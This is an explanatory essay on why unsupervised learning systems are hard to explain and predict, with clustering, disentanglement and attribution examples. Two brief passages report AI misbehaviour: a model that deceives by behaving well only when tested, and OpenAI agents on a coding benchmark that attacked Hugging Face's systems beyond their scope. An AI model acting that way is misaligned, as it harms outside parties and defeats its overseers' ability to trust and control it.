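# Why unsupervised learning systems are hard to explain and predict, and who answers for their outputs

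## What is unsupervised learning, and what would it take to explain or predict it?

Unsupervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program finds structure in data without being given the right answers. Medical researchers use it to look for subtypes of cancer, fraud investigators use it to spot unusual payments, and AI companies use a form of it to build the language models behind chatbots. The people who run the training can describe the procedure completely, but they often cannot say why the resulting model gave a particular answer or what it will do with a request nobody has tried.

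### Kinds of learning

Suppose a program is learning from photographs of cats and dogs. In supervised learning, people first mark each photograph with the right answer, called a label, and the program adjusts itself until its guesses match the labels. In unsupervised learning, the program receives only the photographs. It might sort them into two groups by visual similarity, and the groups might turn out to be cats and dogs, or indoor and outdoor scenes. In self-supervised learning, the program hides a patch of each photograph and learns to fill it in, with the hidden patch serving as the right answer. Some researchers count self-supervised learning as a form of unsupervised learning because nobody labels the data, while others place it between supervised and unsupervised learning.

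Reinforcement learning concerns actions. For example, a program plays a board game many times, receives a reward for each win, and comes to favour moves that tend to lead to wins. Nobody marks individual moves as right or wrong.

Most unsupervised methods group data, compress it or generate more of it. Grouping, or clustering, divides a collection into sets of similar items. K-means, a popular clustering method, forms these sets around centres, and the user chooses how many centres to use. Compression gives each item a representation, a shorter description that keeps the main pattern. A grid of 20 by 20 black and white squares takes 400 binary digits to store square by square, but if the grid is a checkerboard, a short rule reproduces it exactly. If a few squares have flipped colour at random, the rule leaves out those changes, and whether that matters depends on what the user wants the grid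 for. Generation produces new items that resemble the data, such as a photograph of a cat that never existed. To do this, a model has to capture which combinations of details are probable.

Large modern systems usually do these jobs with neural networks, which pass an input through a series of calculations called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. The resulting list of numbers is a representation of the input, which later layers use. Training usually starts from random weights. The program scores the network's performance with a single number, the training objective, and works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that number. It then adjusts every weight slightly to improve the score and repeats this with more data.

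For a language model the standard objective is the error in predicting the next word. (Real systems predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) Let w₁, w₂, …, w_T be the words of a text and θ the weights. For each position t the network gives a probability to every possible next word, and training searches for the θ that minimises

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat". If the network gave "mat" a probability of 0.5 after the first five words, that word adds −log 0.5, or about 0.69, to the total. At a probability of 0.01, it would add about 4.6. Confident mistakes therefore add the most. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words gives the probability of the whole text, so the sum equals −log p_θ(whole text). Minimising this sum fits a probability distribution to the training texts, which is why next-word prediction counts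 as a generative method, even though each step looks like supervised learning with the next word as the label.

The formula has no term for truth, grammar or usefulness. A network that learns some grammar will predict words better than one that does not, so training tends to produce models that write grammatically. But the formula does not specify how the network does this, and two networks could reach the same score by different calculations.

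"Unsupervised" also describes only part of how companies make a chatbot. They first use self-supervised learning on a large body of text to pretrain a model that continues documents. In post-training, they train the model further on example answers that people have written or chosen, which is supervised learning, and then on human ratings or automatic rewards, which is reinforcement learning. A chatbot's knowledge of French verbs probably comes mostly from pretraining, and its polite refusals mostly from post-training. For many answers, the effects of the two stages are hard to separate, so a chatbot's odd behaviour is weak evidence about unsupervised learning itself.

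### The learning algorithm and the trained model

People use the word "algorithm" for both the procedure that trains a model and the model it produces, which causes much confusion about how well anyone understands AI. The learning algorithm, outlined above, is short and fully described in textbooks, and engineers chose every step. The trained model consists of a file of weights and the calculation that uses them. A large language model has billions of these weights, and nobody chose their individual values.

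Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that developers choose the network's general design, the broad type of data and the training method, but the mechanisms inside the model emerge from those ingredients. He compared this to growing a plant. A gardener picks the species and supplies water, light and a trellis, which roughly determine where the plant will grow but not its exact shape.

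Developers have full access to the model's weights, so they can recompute its probabilities for a given input one multiplication at a time. This gives them a complete record of the calculation, but it doesn't show which steps mattered or what the numbers represent. One obstacle to interpreting the record is superposition, in which a network uses the same units to represent many concepts.

### Four tasks

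A complaint that nobody understands a model can refer to a failure at any of four tasks.

| Task | Example | What success would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what training will produce | A company estimates how well a larger language model will score on a test before paying to train it | The finished model's score matches the estimate |
| Predicting the output for a given input | A filter estimates whether a model's reply to a request will break safety rules | The estimates hold for new requests |
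| Explaining one output | A customer asks why a model flagged a payment as suspicious | The answer names what led to that flag, and changing it would have changed the result |
| Explaining the model as a whole | A researcher describes the general method by which the model turns inputs into outputs | The description accounts for behaviour across many inputs, including untried ones |

In everyday speech, people often don't distinguish between understanding a system and being able to predict it. For *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), researchers asked 20 online workers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, without mentioning prediction, and most brought up predictability. Twenty people are too few for a firm percentage. One worker also thought a system could be too predictable, saying, "If it's too predictable then I wonder what the point of having it is."

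That worry is smaller once we specify what we want to predict. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper by researchers in Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere, gives the example of a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech. The company hopes for wording it could not have guessed, but still wants to know beforehand whether the speech will be offensive. The paper defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety, which does not require foreseeing the system's full behaviour.

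The same researchers imagine six systems for driving cars, all with the same average performance of 62.5 per cent. One system's success depends on how winding the road is, so a simple one-variable formula predicts it well. Another's depends on fog in the same way, and the success of two more depends on both conditions. Any pattern in the last two systems' success is much more complicated, if there is one at all. Predicting what training will produce is therefore different from predicting the output for a given input. A developer could have forecast the 62.5 per cent perfectly before training and still be unable to tell a passenger whether tonight's trip over the mountains will end safely.

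The driving example also shows that people can predict a system's behavior without being able to explain it. The formula that forecasts success from the bends in the road is a second, much smaller model. It can use inputs that the driving system never uses, and its builder doesn't need to know how the driving system works inside. A real example is AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It has produced structures for more than 200 million proteins, and comparisons with data show that a high fraction are very accurate. Beisbart (2026) argues in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that given this record, it seems fair to believe that the network's next prediction will be at least an excellent approximation. A biologist can believe this without knowing how the network arrives at a shape.

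It is also possible to explain something without being able to predict it. Amodei lists snowflakes, economies and cellular automata among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change colour by a fixed rule about their neighbours. The rule may fit on one line, and it explains everything that happens on the grid, but for some rules nobody knows a faster way to find the pattern after a thousand steps than to run them all. The same is true of some single events. If a delivery robot fails because a van blocked its camera for two seconds, an investigator can establish the cause from the recording, though nobody could have predicted the failure that morning.

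*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also uses the example of a failed delivery robot, and concludes that the key question is whether people could have anticipated the failure, since that would have told them where to send the robot. This seems right for deployment decisions, but it is less convincing for someone affected by a system's decision. Amodei points out that the law requires mortgage decisions to be explainable. A refused applicant gains little from hearing that the refusal was statistically predictable.

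Explaining one output is also different from explaining the whole model. An analyst may show that the word "refund" led a filter to mark one email as spam without knowing how the filter treats other emails. Someone who knows how the filter generally works may still be unable to explain its decision on the one email a customer complained about.

How well a model's behaviour can be predicted without an explanation depends on the behaviour. A second model that forecasts the first one's successes learns from past cases, so it works where future cases resemble them. A good record of past performance can therefore stand in for an explanation when predicting ordinary errors. Amodei is mainly concerned with behaviour for which this may fail. He argues that because developers do not understand the mechanisms inside their models, they "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful actions that nobody intended.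 Deception is the hardest case, since a deceptive model might behave well whenever someone tests it. Amodei likens testing for it to asking a suspected terrorist whether they are one. Examining the mechanism may be the only way to predict rare behaviour that a model might conceal.

### Senses of opacity

Philosophers call a system opaque to a person who does not or cannot know its relevant workings. Much of the debate starts from a definition that Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, gave in 2009 when writing about computer simulations. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity is therefore always relative to someone, so a model can be more opaque to its users than to its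 engineers, and a discovery can make it less opaque to both.

A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), applies the idea to chatbots. Neither users nor engineers can follow the steps to an output in real time, and they may not always be able to do so afterwards. The post adds that the running copy of the model has no clear access to its own workings either. Asking a chatbot for its reasons therefore produces more text, which may not match the calculation behind the original output.

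Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, shows that Humphreys's definition does not settle which elements of a calculation are relevant. If the elements are large stages, there are few of them, and a scientist can know what each one produced. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. To fix the definition, Durán and Formanek proposed that a computation is opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart finds this too narrow, since people may want to understand why a result came out as it did, as well as know that it was calculated correctly. He instead defines a method as opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

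That last definition suits neural networks best. An engineer can inspect both the large stages (the layers) and the single multiplications, and nobody seriously doubts that the computer multiplied correctly. But the engineer lacks an intermediate description that a person could use to explain why the network gave this answer and not another.

Beisbart's 2021 paper deals with simulations such as climate models. Climate scientists write the equations that the computer solves, so they know what the program is meant to represent even when they cannot follow its calculations. Boge argues that AI systems are opaque in the same way as complex simulations, and in a new way as well. With a trained network, people must also work out what the system has learned from its data, which nobody specified in advance.

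Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) divides opacity differently, by its source: companies keep some systems secret, many people lack the skill to read code, and some machine-learning systems work at a scale and in a way that even skilled readers with full access can't understand. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* notes that Burrell never defines opacity, and that the opacity of scale is a variant of Humphreys's notion. Burrell's division is still useful because each source needs a different remedy. Disclosure rules can end secrecy and education can spread skill, but neither helps a developer who already has the skill, the code and the weights.

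A record can be too large for people to analyze even when all of it is in plain English. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Investigators could read what the agents had written while they worked, and one agent had noted that the attack was "outside intended scope". VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, that the investigators had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were themselves often unreliable.

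### What developers say about their own understanding

Amodei, who heads an AI company, admits in his essay that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He contrasts this with a food-delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. When a language model summarises a financial document, he writes, nobody can say precisely why it chose certain words over others, or why it sometimes errs despite usually being accurate. In the terms used above, this is a failure to explain single outputs, which reflects a failure to explain the model as a whole.

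Amodei also calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", but his essay lists other things, some of them artificial, that people understand only in principle. He was arguing for more research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, and Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage from that research. But a company has little to gain from telling customers that it cannot explain its product, and his admission matches what outside researchers report. Anthropic's stated goal for 2027 was that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems". It could meet that goal and still be far from explaining every output, much as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without a full theory of the body.

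By September 2026 the statements had become more varied. In a column written the day after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, VandeHei and Allen concluded that AI's makers cannot fully control it because they do not fully understand it. The people they quote support that only in part, since they are talking about different things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of such capable AI. He was describing its effects on the world, and his statement could be true even of a machine whose every part was understood. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety research group that does not develop such models, said that developers are much less able to design specific behaviours than the writers of ordinary software, and that "you're sort of growing it". That is close to Amodei's point about training. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic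 that stress-tests its models, wrote that alignment auditing, which checks whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, "is starting to get really hard" and needs new techniques, perhaps ones for examining the model's internals.

Hubinger's remark fits a more specific admission from the same company a few weeks earlier. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic said it was "less confident" in its assessment of an unreleased model than it had been in earlier reports. The company's most concrete tests, which set models particular tasks, no longer registered increases in capability. This is a problem for prediction more than for explanation, because developers check forecasts of a model's abilities against measurements, and those tests no longer distinguished a stronger model from a weaker one.

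## What does a model learn when nobody supplies the right answers?

In supervised learning, the labels provide an outside standard for comparing models, and the better model matches more labels on new examples. Unsupervised learning has no such standard, so the training objective determines which results rank higher. People choose that objective, the units of the data, and settings called hyperparameters, such as the number of clusters. Two careful analysts can therefore find different structure in the same data, and the data alone may not show that either is wrong.

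### K-means on four points

Once the user has chosen the number of clusters, k, a k-means program places k centres, often on randomly chosen data points, and assigns every point to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, assigns the points again, and repeats these steps until no point changes cluster. No step can increase the within-cluster sum of squares,

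W = Σⱼ Σ_{x in cluster j} ‖x − mⱼ‖²

where mⱼ is the centre of cluster j and ‖x − mⱼ‖ is the distance from a point to that centre. A low W means that the points lie close to their centres.

The points (0,0), (0,4), (6,0) and (6,4) are the corners of a rectangle and can be split into two clusters in several ways. Grouping by the first coordinate puts (0,0) with (0,4) and (6,0) with (6,4). The centres are then (0,2) and (6,2), and every point is 2 away from its centre, so W, the sum of the squared distances, is 4 × 2² = 16. Grouping by the second coordinate puts the centres at (3,0) and (3,4), with every point 3 away, so W = 4 × 3² = 36. Pairing opposite corners gives 52, and separating one corner from the other three gives about 34.7, so grouping by the first coordinate gives the lowest W.

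Doubling the second coordinate changes the points to (0,0), (0,8), (6,0) and (6,8). Grouping by the first coordinate now gives 4 × 4² = 64, while grouping by the second still gives 36. Grouping by the second coordinate is therefore now best, although only the unit of measurement has changed. Any factor above 1.5 has the same effect, and converting a weight from kilograms to pounds multiplies it by about 2.2.

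A common remedy is to divide each variable by its standard deviation, a measure of its typical spread. Here the standard deviations are 3 and 2, and dividing by them turns the rectangle into a square, so the two groupings tie. An analyst who standardises the variables this way is judging that a typical difference in one should count as much as a typical difference in the other. This judgement is often sensible, but the four points contain no evidence for or against it.

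The result also depends on the starting centres. Suppose the program starts on the original rectangle with centres at (0,0) and (0,4). The point (6,0) is nearer to the first centre and (6,4) is nearer to the second, so the program groups by the second coordinate. The next round changes nothing, and the program stops at W = 36, although a W of 16 was possible. Two of the six possible pairs of starting points give this worse result. The seed, which is the number that fixes a computer's random choices, can therefore decide the grouping by itself. Users normally run k-means several times and keep the result with the lowest W.

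Minimizing W cannot determine k, the number of clusters, because the lowest possible W keeps falling as clusters are added. For the original rectangle, it is 52 with one cluster, 16 with two, 8 with three and 0 with four. *Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) describes a popular rule of thumb, the elbow method. One version divides the lowest W for k − 1 clusters by the lowest W for k, and picks the k with the largest ratio. The rectangle gives 52/16 = 3.25 for two clusters and 16/8 = 2 for three, so the rule picks two. This version can't pick one cluster, so it reports at least two groups even in data that have none. Some analysts also want clusters that follow short, readable rules, which usually means a higher W.

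### An impossibility theorem

Even a better method may not remove the need for such choices. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can combine three properties that each look reasonable. The theorem covers methods that take a dissimilarity for every pair of items, such as the distance between two villages, and return a partition, which places every item in exactly one cluster.

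- Scale-invariance: multiplying every dissimilarity by the same positive number leaves the partition unchanged.
- Richness: for every possible partition of the items, some set of dissimilarities makes the method return it.
- Consistency: if someone takes the partition that the method returned, reduces dissimilarities within its clusters and increases those between them, the method returns the same partition again.

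Scale-invariance concerns changes that multiply every distance by the same factor, such as switching a map from miles to kilometres. Doubling one coordinate in the rectangle was a different kind of change, because it lengthened some distances and left others alone. If both coordinates double, the two totals become 64 and 144, and the original grouping still has the lower total. K-means with a fixed k is scale-invariant, but it lacks richness because it can never return a partition with a different number of clusters.

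Three villages are enough to show the conflict. Suppose a method has all three properties. By richness, some set of distances makes it put the villages in one cluster. Say the shortest of these distances is 10 kilometres. Consistency lets us shrink distances within a cluster without changing the partition, so the villages stay together when all three distances are 10 kilometres. By richness, another set of distances makes the method put each village in its own cluster. Say the longest of these is 50 kilometres. Consistency also lets us stretch distances between clusters, so the villages stay apart when all three distances are 50 kilometres. But the second arrangement is the first with every distance multiplied by five, so scale-invariance requires the same partition for both, which is a contradiction.

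Banning these two extreme partitions doesn't help much. Kleinberg showed that the same conflict arises between any partition and a finer one made by splitting its clusters, and with four or more items, some such pairs remain after the ban.

Most critics of the theorem object to the consistency axiom. Suppose a method puts all of a shop's customers in one cluster. Their habits then change so that the customers within each half become nearly identical, while the two halves stay as far apart as before. No two customers have become less alike, so under consistency the method must keep them all in one cluster, although most people would now see two. Cohen-Addad and colleagues argue that consistency should apply only while the natural number of clusters, as measured by the elbow method, stays the same. The three axioms are then compatible, and single linkage, which repeatedly joins the two groups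 whose closest members are nearest to each other, satisfies them all. K-means satisfies them only on favourable data. The proof for k-means requires every point to be more than 5.3 times as far from any other cluster's centre as from its own, and no cluster to be more than one and a half times the size of another, and the rectangle does not meet these conditions.

Another way out is for the method to return a tree of nested clusters, as when a collection of pets divides into cats and dogs and then into breeds. A tree can keep the single cluster of customers and show the two halves inside it. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) proves that versions of all three axioms can hold together for trees, along with a requirement that the order in which the items are listed makes no difference. Several standard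 methods fail to meet these requirements, but single linkage meets them if it can join more than two groups at once. Otherwise, given three equally distant villages, it would have to join one pair first, and the choice of pair would depend on the order of the list.

This removes the impossibility but doesn't give a unique answer. Kuroda and colleagues found uncountably many methods that satisfy their axioms, and many of these produce trees that can't be combined into a single larger tree. However, any finite number of the methods agree on clusters that are far enough apart, so the choice of method matters most where groups lie close together or overlap.

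The theorem rules out only one list of ideals, and the most disputed item on that list has sensible replacements, so people overstate the result when they take it to mean, as they sometimes do, that clustering is hopeless. The rectangle example shows a more practical problem that changing the axioms cannot fix. All of these results start from dissimilarities that somebody has already supplied, and in the rectangle example the choice of units determined those dissimilarities before any clustering began.

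### Hidden factors

Similar problems affect methods that compress data. Researchers have often hoped that the numbers in a learned representation would match the causes of the data. Suppose a set of pictures shows a ball that varies in size and brightness. A disentangled representation would store size in one number and brightness in another, so changing the ball's size would change only the first number. Such a representation would be much easier to explain, because a person could say what each number stood for.

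Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that no method can learn disentangled representations from arbitrary unlabelled data without inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences among solutions that fit the data equally well.

The simplest case has two factors. Let z₁ be the ball's size and z₂ its brightness, each measured from its average, and let both be independent standard normal variables, which follow the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

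u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

This amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees. Large bright balls have a high u, and small bright balls have a high v. The joint probability density of z₁ and z₂ is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

which depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin. Since u² + v² = z₁² + z₂², turning the axes leaves the density as it was, and u and v are also independent standard normal variables.

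Suppose one program draws a ball from its size and brightness, while another starts from two other numbers, u and v, calculates the size as (u − v)/√2 and the brightness as (u + v)/√2, and draws the same ball. Both programs produce every possible picture with the same probability, so no collection of pictures can show which pair of factors is the true one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data would not help. By contrast, some simple supervised methods are guaranteed to approach the best possible answer as the number of labelled examples grows. A person would immediately choose size and brightness, but only because they already know something about balls.

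This example is easy because bell curves look the same from every angle, but the theorem covers any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. The proof reduces the general case to the easy one by replacing each factor's value with its percentile, and each percentile with the value that a standard normal variable has at that percentile. The factors are now independent standard normals. The proof then rotates them so that each new factor mixes all the old ones, and undoes the two conversions. The new factors have exactly the same joint distribution as the originals, yet a small change in any one original factor changes all of them. Infinitely many rotations work, so there are infinitely many alternative sets of factors.

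The theorem concerns arbitrary data, but real pictures are not arbitrary. A network's design might lead it to learn size and brightness rather than mixtures of the two. This works only if the design favours one solution and that solution matches how the pictures were made.

To see how often that happens, Locatello and colleagues tested six methods based on the variational autoencoder, in which one neural network compresses an image into a few numbers (ten in this study) and another rebuilds the image from them. Each method changes the training objective to encourage disentanglement, and a hyperparameter sets how strongly. The researchers tried six strengths for each method and 50 seeds for each strength, on seven sets of simple images whose true factors they knew. They scored the resulting models, more than 12,000 in total, with six measures of disentanglement.

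On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent came from the random seed. In many cases, a good run with a poor setting scored higher than a bad run with a good setting.

The researchers found no reliable way to recognise the good runs without labels. Quantities that need no labels, such as the error in rebuilding the images, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. Borrowing settings from another data set worked little better. Even when the measure stayed the same, a setting that scored best on one data set matched or beat a randomly chosen model on another in 59.3 per cent of trials.

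The percentages depend on the methods and settings in the study. A wider range of strengths might have explained more of the variance. But the main result held when *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to over 14,000 models and eight data sets, including one of real photographs of a robotic arm. The shares were again 37 and 59 per cent. Even when the true factors are known, people have to decide what should count as finding them, and the longer study showed how much depends on the measure they choose. Two models looked about equally disentangled to the researchers, but one measure scored them 0.66 and 0.33, while another scored them 0.77 and 0.94, reversing their order.

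### When the answer is unique

Researchers on identifiability study which extra information or assumptions would single out one solution. Much of this work grew out of independent component analysis, which tries to recover separate sources from recordings that mix them, such as two voices picked up by two microphones. If each recording is a weighted sum of the sources, and at most one source is normally distributed, the solution is unique apart from the order and scale of the sources. If the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function, there are infinitely many solutions. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) traces this result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen in 1999 and credits later researchers with a remedy that uses additional information about each observation.

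The ball pictures show why this can help. Suppose each picture comes with a note of whether it was taken by day or at night. The variance of size is 1 in both conditions, but the variance of brightness is 1 by day and 4 at night. By day, u and v are independent, as before. At night their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, which is not zero, so they are dependent. A learner that looks for factors that are independent in both conditions can therefore reject u and v. It could not do so from the pictures alone, so the notes act as a weak kind of label.

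*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) proves a form of uniqueness without any notes. The theorem assumes that the hidden factors follow a mixture of several normal distributions, and that the generator, the function that turns factors into observations, is made of pieces that are each linear apart from a constant shift. Many neural networks have this form. Further conditions rule out coincidences and symmetries. In particular, no rotation, stretch or shift of the factors may leave the mixture unchanged, which excludes the single round bell curve of the ball example.

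Under these conditions, the data determine both the distribution of the factors and the generator, up to one overall rotation, stretch and shift. The remaining ambiguity includes the 45-degree rotation that mixed size with brightness. To separate the individual factors, Wu must also assume that they are independent within each component of the mixture. The theorem also requires knowing the exact distribution of the observations, which no finite data set can provide.

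In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) call a model statistically identifiable if every training run produces the same representation, up to some simple transformation such as a rotation. The model is structurally identifiable if that representation also matches the hidden factors that generated the data. A model could be statistically but not structurally identifiable if it learned the same wrong representation on every run.

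Nelson and colleagues proved that representations in a broad class of models, including language models and autoencoders, are nearly the same from one training run to the next, apart from rotations, reflections and shifts. The remaining difference is small if the later part of the network roughly preserves distances, a condition they admit is difficult to test. Running independent component analysis (ICA) on the representations can remove most of the leftover rotation. In a model trained on microscope images of cells, this separated biological differences from those caused by processing the samples in separate batches. Nelson and colleagues had to add assumptions about how the data arose to show that a representation matches the true factors behind the data.

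These theorems describe models that have reached the best possible value of the training objective, but real training only gets close. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gap matters for a family of models that includes next-word predictors. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and both use all the dimensions available to them, their representations are the same up to a linear transformation. But two models that give almost the same probabilities can have very different representations.

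Their proof constructs two models that favour the same answer for each input but arrange the inputs differently internally. As both models become more confident in those answers, the small probabilities on which they disagree shrink towards zero, but their internal arrangements remain just as different. Nielsen and colleagues found similar differences between image classifiers trained with labels, so supervised learning doesn't always determine the representation either. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, which suggests that size may reduce the problem in practice.

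The same difficulty affects sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal representations as combinations of a few features from a long list, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data with different random seeds. In one case, with about 131,000 features and Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that a list of features is a useful way to divide up the representations, but should not be treated as the complete list of features the model really uses.

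Later work makes that figure look less alarming. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild the representations and preserve the model's predictions. Each unstable feature has little effect on its own. Using artificial data with known features, they also showed that different runs can recover the same small region of the representation but divide it into different individual features. This resembles the ball example, where the axes can vary within a fixed plane of possible balls. An explanation that names a single feature is therefore more trustworthy if that feature reappears with another seed.

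### Human choices behind objective-looking results

An unsupervised program's results can look free of human bias because nobody tells it what to find, and this is partly true. Suppose half the patients in a study took a drug, and a clustering program given only the patients' gene activity separates the treated patients from the rest. This is arguably better evidence that the drug had an effect than if a supervised model had been trained to tell the two groups apart and succeeded, because nobody built the distinction into the clustering.

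When a program clusters patients by their genetic data, people still decide which genes to measure, in which patients, how to compare two patients and how many clusters to ask for. They often leave hyperparameters at the software's default values, which may have nothing to do with the problem. They also name the clusters afterwards. If most of the people in a genetic database have European ancestry, a program that compresses the data will mainly preserve the variation among those people, even if its objective is neutral.

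The groupings these methods produce depend on their users' assumptions. In the rectangle example, whoever picked the units also picked the grouping. The result can still reveal a pattern that users did not expect, because nobody can foresee what a choice of distance measure will imply for a million records. But if the choice rests on a bad assumption, a pattern that follows from it is no more reliable for being unexpected. An analyst could invent a distance measure to produce any grouping at all, but colleagues would distrust it, and most analysts use a handful of simple measures. This narrows the range of results without reducing it to one, because ordinary distance gave both groupings of the rectangle.

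Users can test a result, such as a set of clusters, against evidence that played no part in producing it. Repeating the analysis on random parts of the data shows whether the clusters are stable, but stable clusters may still depend on the choice of units. Cancer researchers who cluster tumours by gene activity often go further and compare how long the patients in each cluster survive. If survival differs by more than chance would explain, the clusters contain medical information that the analyst did not supply. Another grouping of the same tumours might still be better at predicting which patients will respond to a drug.

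## How can an output be explained when there is no label?

If a clustering program places a patient's tumour in a group with poor survival, the patient's doctor will want to know why. For supervised models, researchers usually answer such questions with attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 90 per cent probability of showing a dog. An attribution method can cover each part of the photograph in turn and score that part by how far the probability falls. This requires a single number to track, in this case the probability that the photograph shows a dog.

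An unsupervised model may return hundreds of unnamed numbers. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) contrasts this with a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying from prostate cancer with and without treatment. A doctor knows what both predictions mean and can ask for an explanation of either, or of the difference between them. If a model instead turns the patient's data into a representation for clustering, the doctor has no obvious number to ask about.

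### Choosing a number to explain

Crabbé and van der Schaar solve this by measuring how far the representation moves when parts of the input change. Let f(x) be the representation of an input x. For any altered version x̃ of that input, they calculate

g(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩ = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) fⱼ(x̃)

The function g is the inner product of the two representations, found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results. An ordinary attribution method can then treat g as if it were the probability of a class. The method must be linear, as most popular ones are, meaning that its scores for a sum of two functions equal the sum of its scores for each.

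A much simplified chest X-ray might have only two measurements, the amount of printed text on the image (t) and the strength of a shadow in the lungs (s). A network turns them into the representation (2t, s). A sick patient's image has t = 1 and s = 1, so its representation is (2, 1), and g equals 4t̃ + s̃. If a missing part is represented by zero, the text scores 4 and the shadow scores 1. These scores add up to 5, the squared length of the representation (2² + 1²). Crabbé and van der Schaar proved that the scores always add up to the squared length, apart from a constant, if the attribution method's scores normally add up to the output.

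The user has to choose the attribution method and often a baseline, which replaces missing parts of the input with something like black pixels or a blur. To check the attribution scores, Crabbé and van der Schaar masked the highest-scoring parts of handwritten digits, heart recordings and small photographs. This moved the representations much further than masking parts at random.

Another kind of explanation identifies relevant training examples. The simplest version lists those whose representations are closest to the new input's. In the same tests, the examples with the highest scores shared the new input's class far more often than those with the lowest scores, although the models were never given the classes. Other versions estimate how the model's error would have changed if a given example had been left out of training. Crabbé and van der Schaar saw no obvious way to apply these to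 models that learn by comparing pairs of inputs. *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) has since used such estimates to trace self-supervised representations back to influential training examples.

Disentangled representations, in which each number is meant to stand for one factor, do not seem to make the inner product unnecessary. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 models designed for disentanglement on each of two image collections and mapped which pixels affected each number. The maps were hard to interpret. Pushing harder for disentanglement made the maps for different numbers slightly more distinct on one collection and more alike on the other. Two numbers can have different meanings and still depend on the same pixels, since a shape's position and its size, for example, both show at its edges.

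### Comparing with chosen examples

A label-free score shows what shaped a representation, but a doctor is more likely to ask why an X-ray resembles those of sick patients. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, developed a method called COCOA for questions like this. The user chooses a corpus C of examples to compare the input with, and a foil F of examples to contrast it with. COCOA then explains the number

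q(x) = (average of sim(x, c) over C) − (average of sim(x, v) over F)

where sim is the inner product of two representations divided by both their lengths. It equals 1 when the representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

In the X-ray example, suppose the corpus is one sick patient whose image has no text, represented as (0, 1), and the foil is one healthy person whose image has text, represented as (2, 0). The original patient's similarity is 0.45 to the corpus and 0.89 to the foil, so q is about −0.45. Erasing the text raises q to 1, while erasing the shadow lowers it to −1. The shadow therefore raises the image's similarity to the corpus relative to the foil, and the text lowers it. The label-free method gave both parts positive scores for the same image and network because it measures something different.

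In some tests, Lin and colleagues used 100 corpus examples for each class and 1,500 random images as the foil. Even a single corpus example could work well, and the results changed little beyond 20. For CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions, a caption can replace the corpus, so a user can ask which pixels make a photograph look like a mountain rather than clouds. Label-free scores for the same photograph were spread over both the mountain and the clouds.

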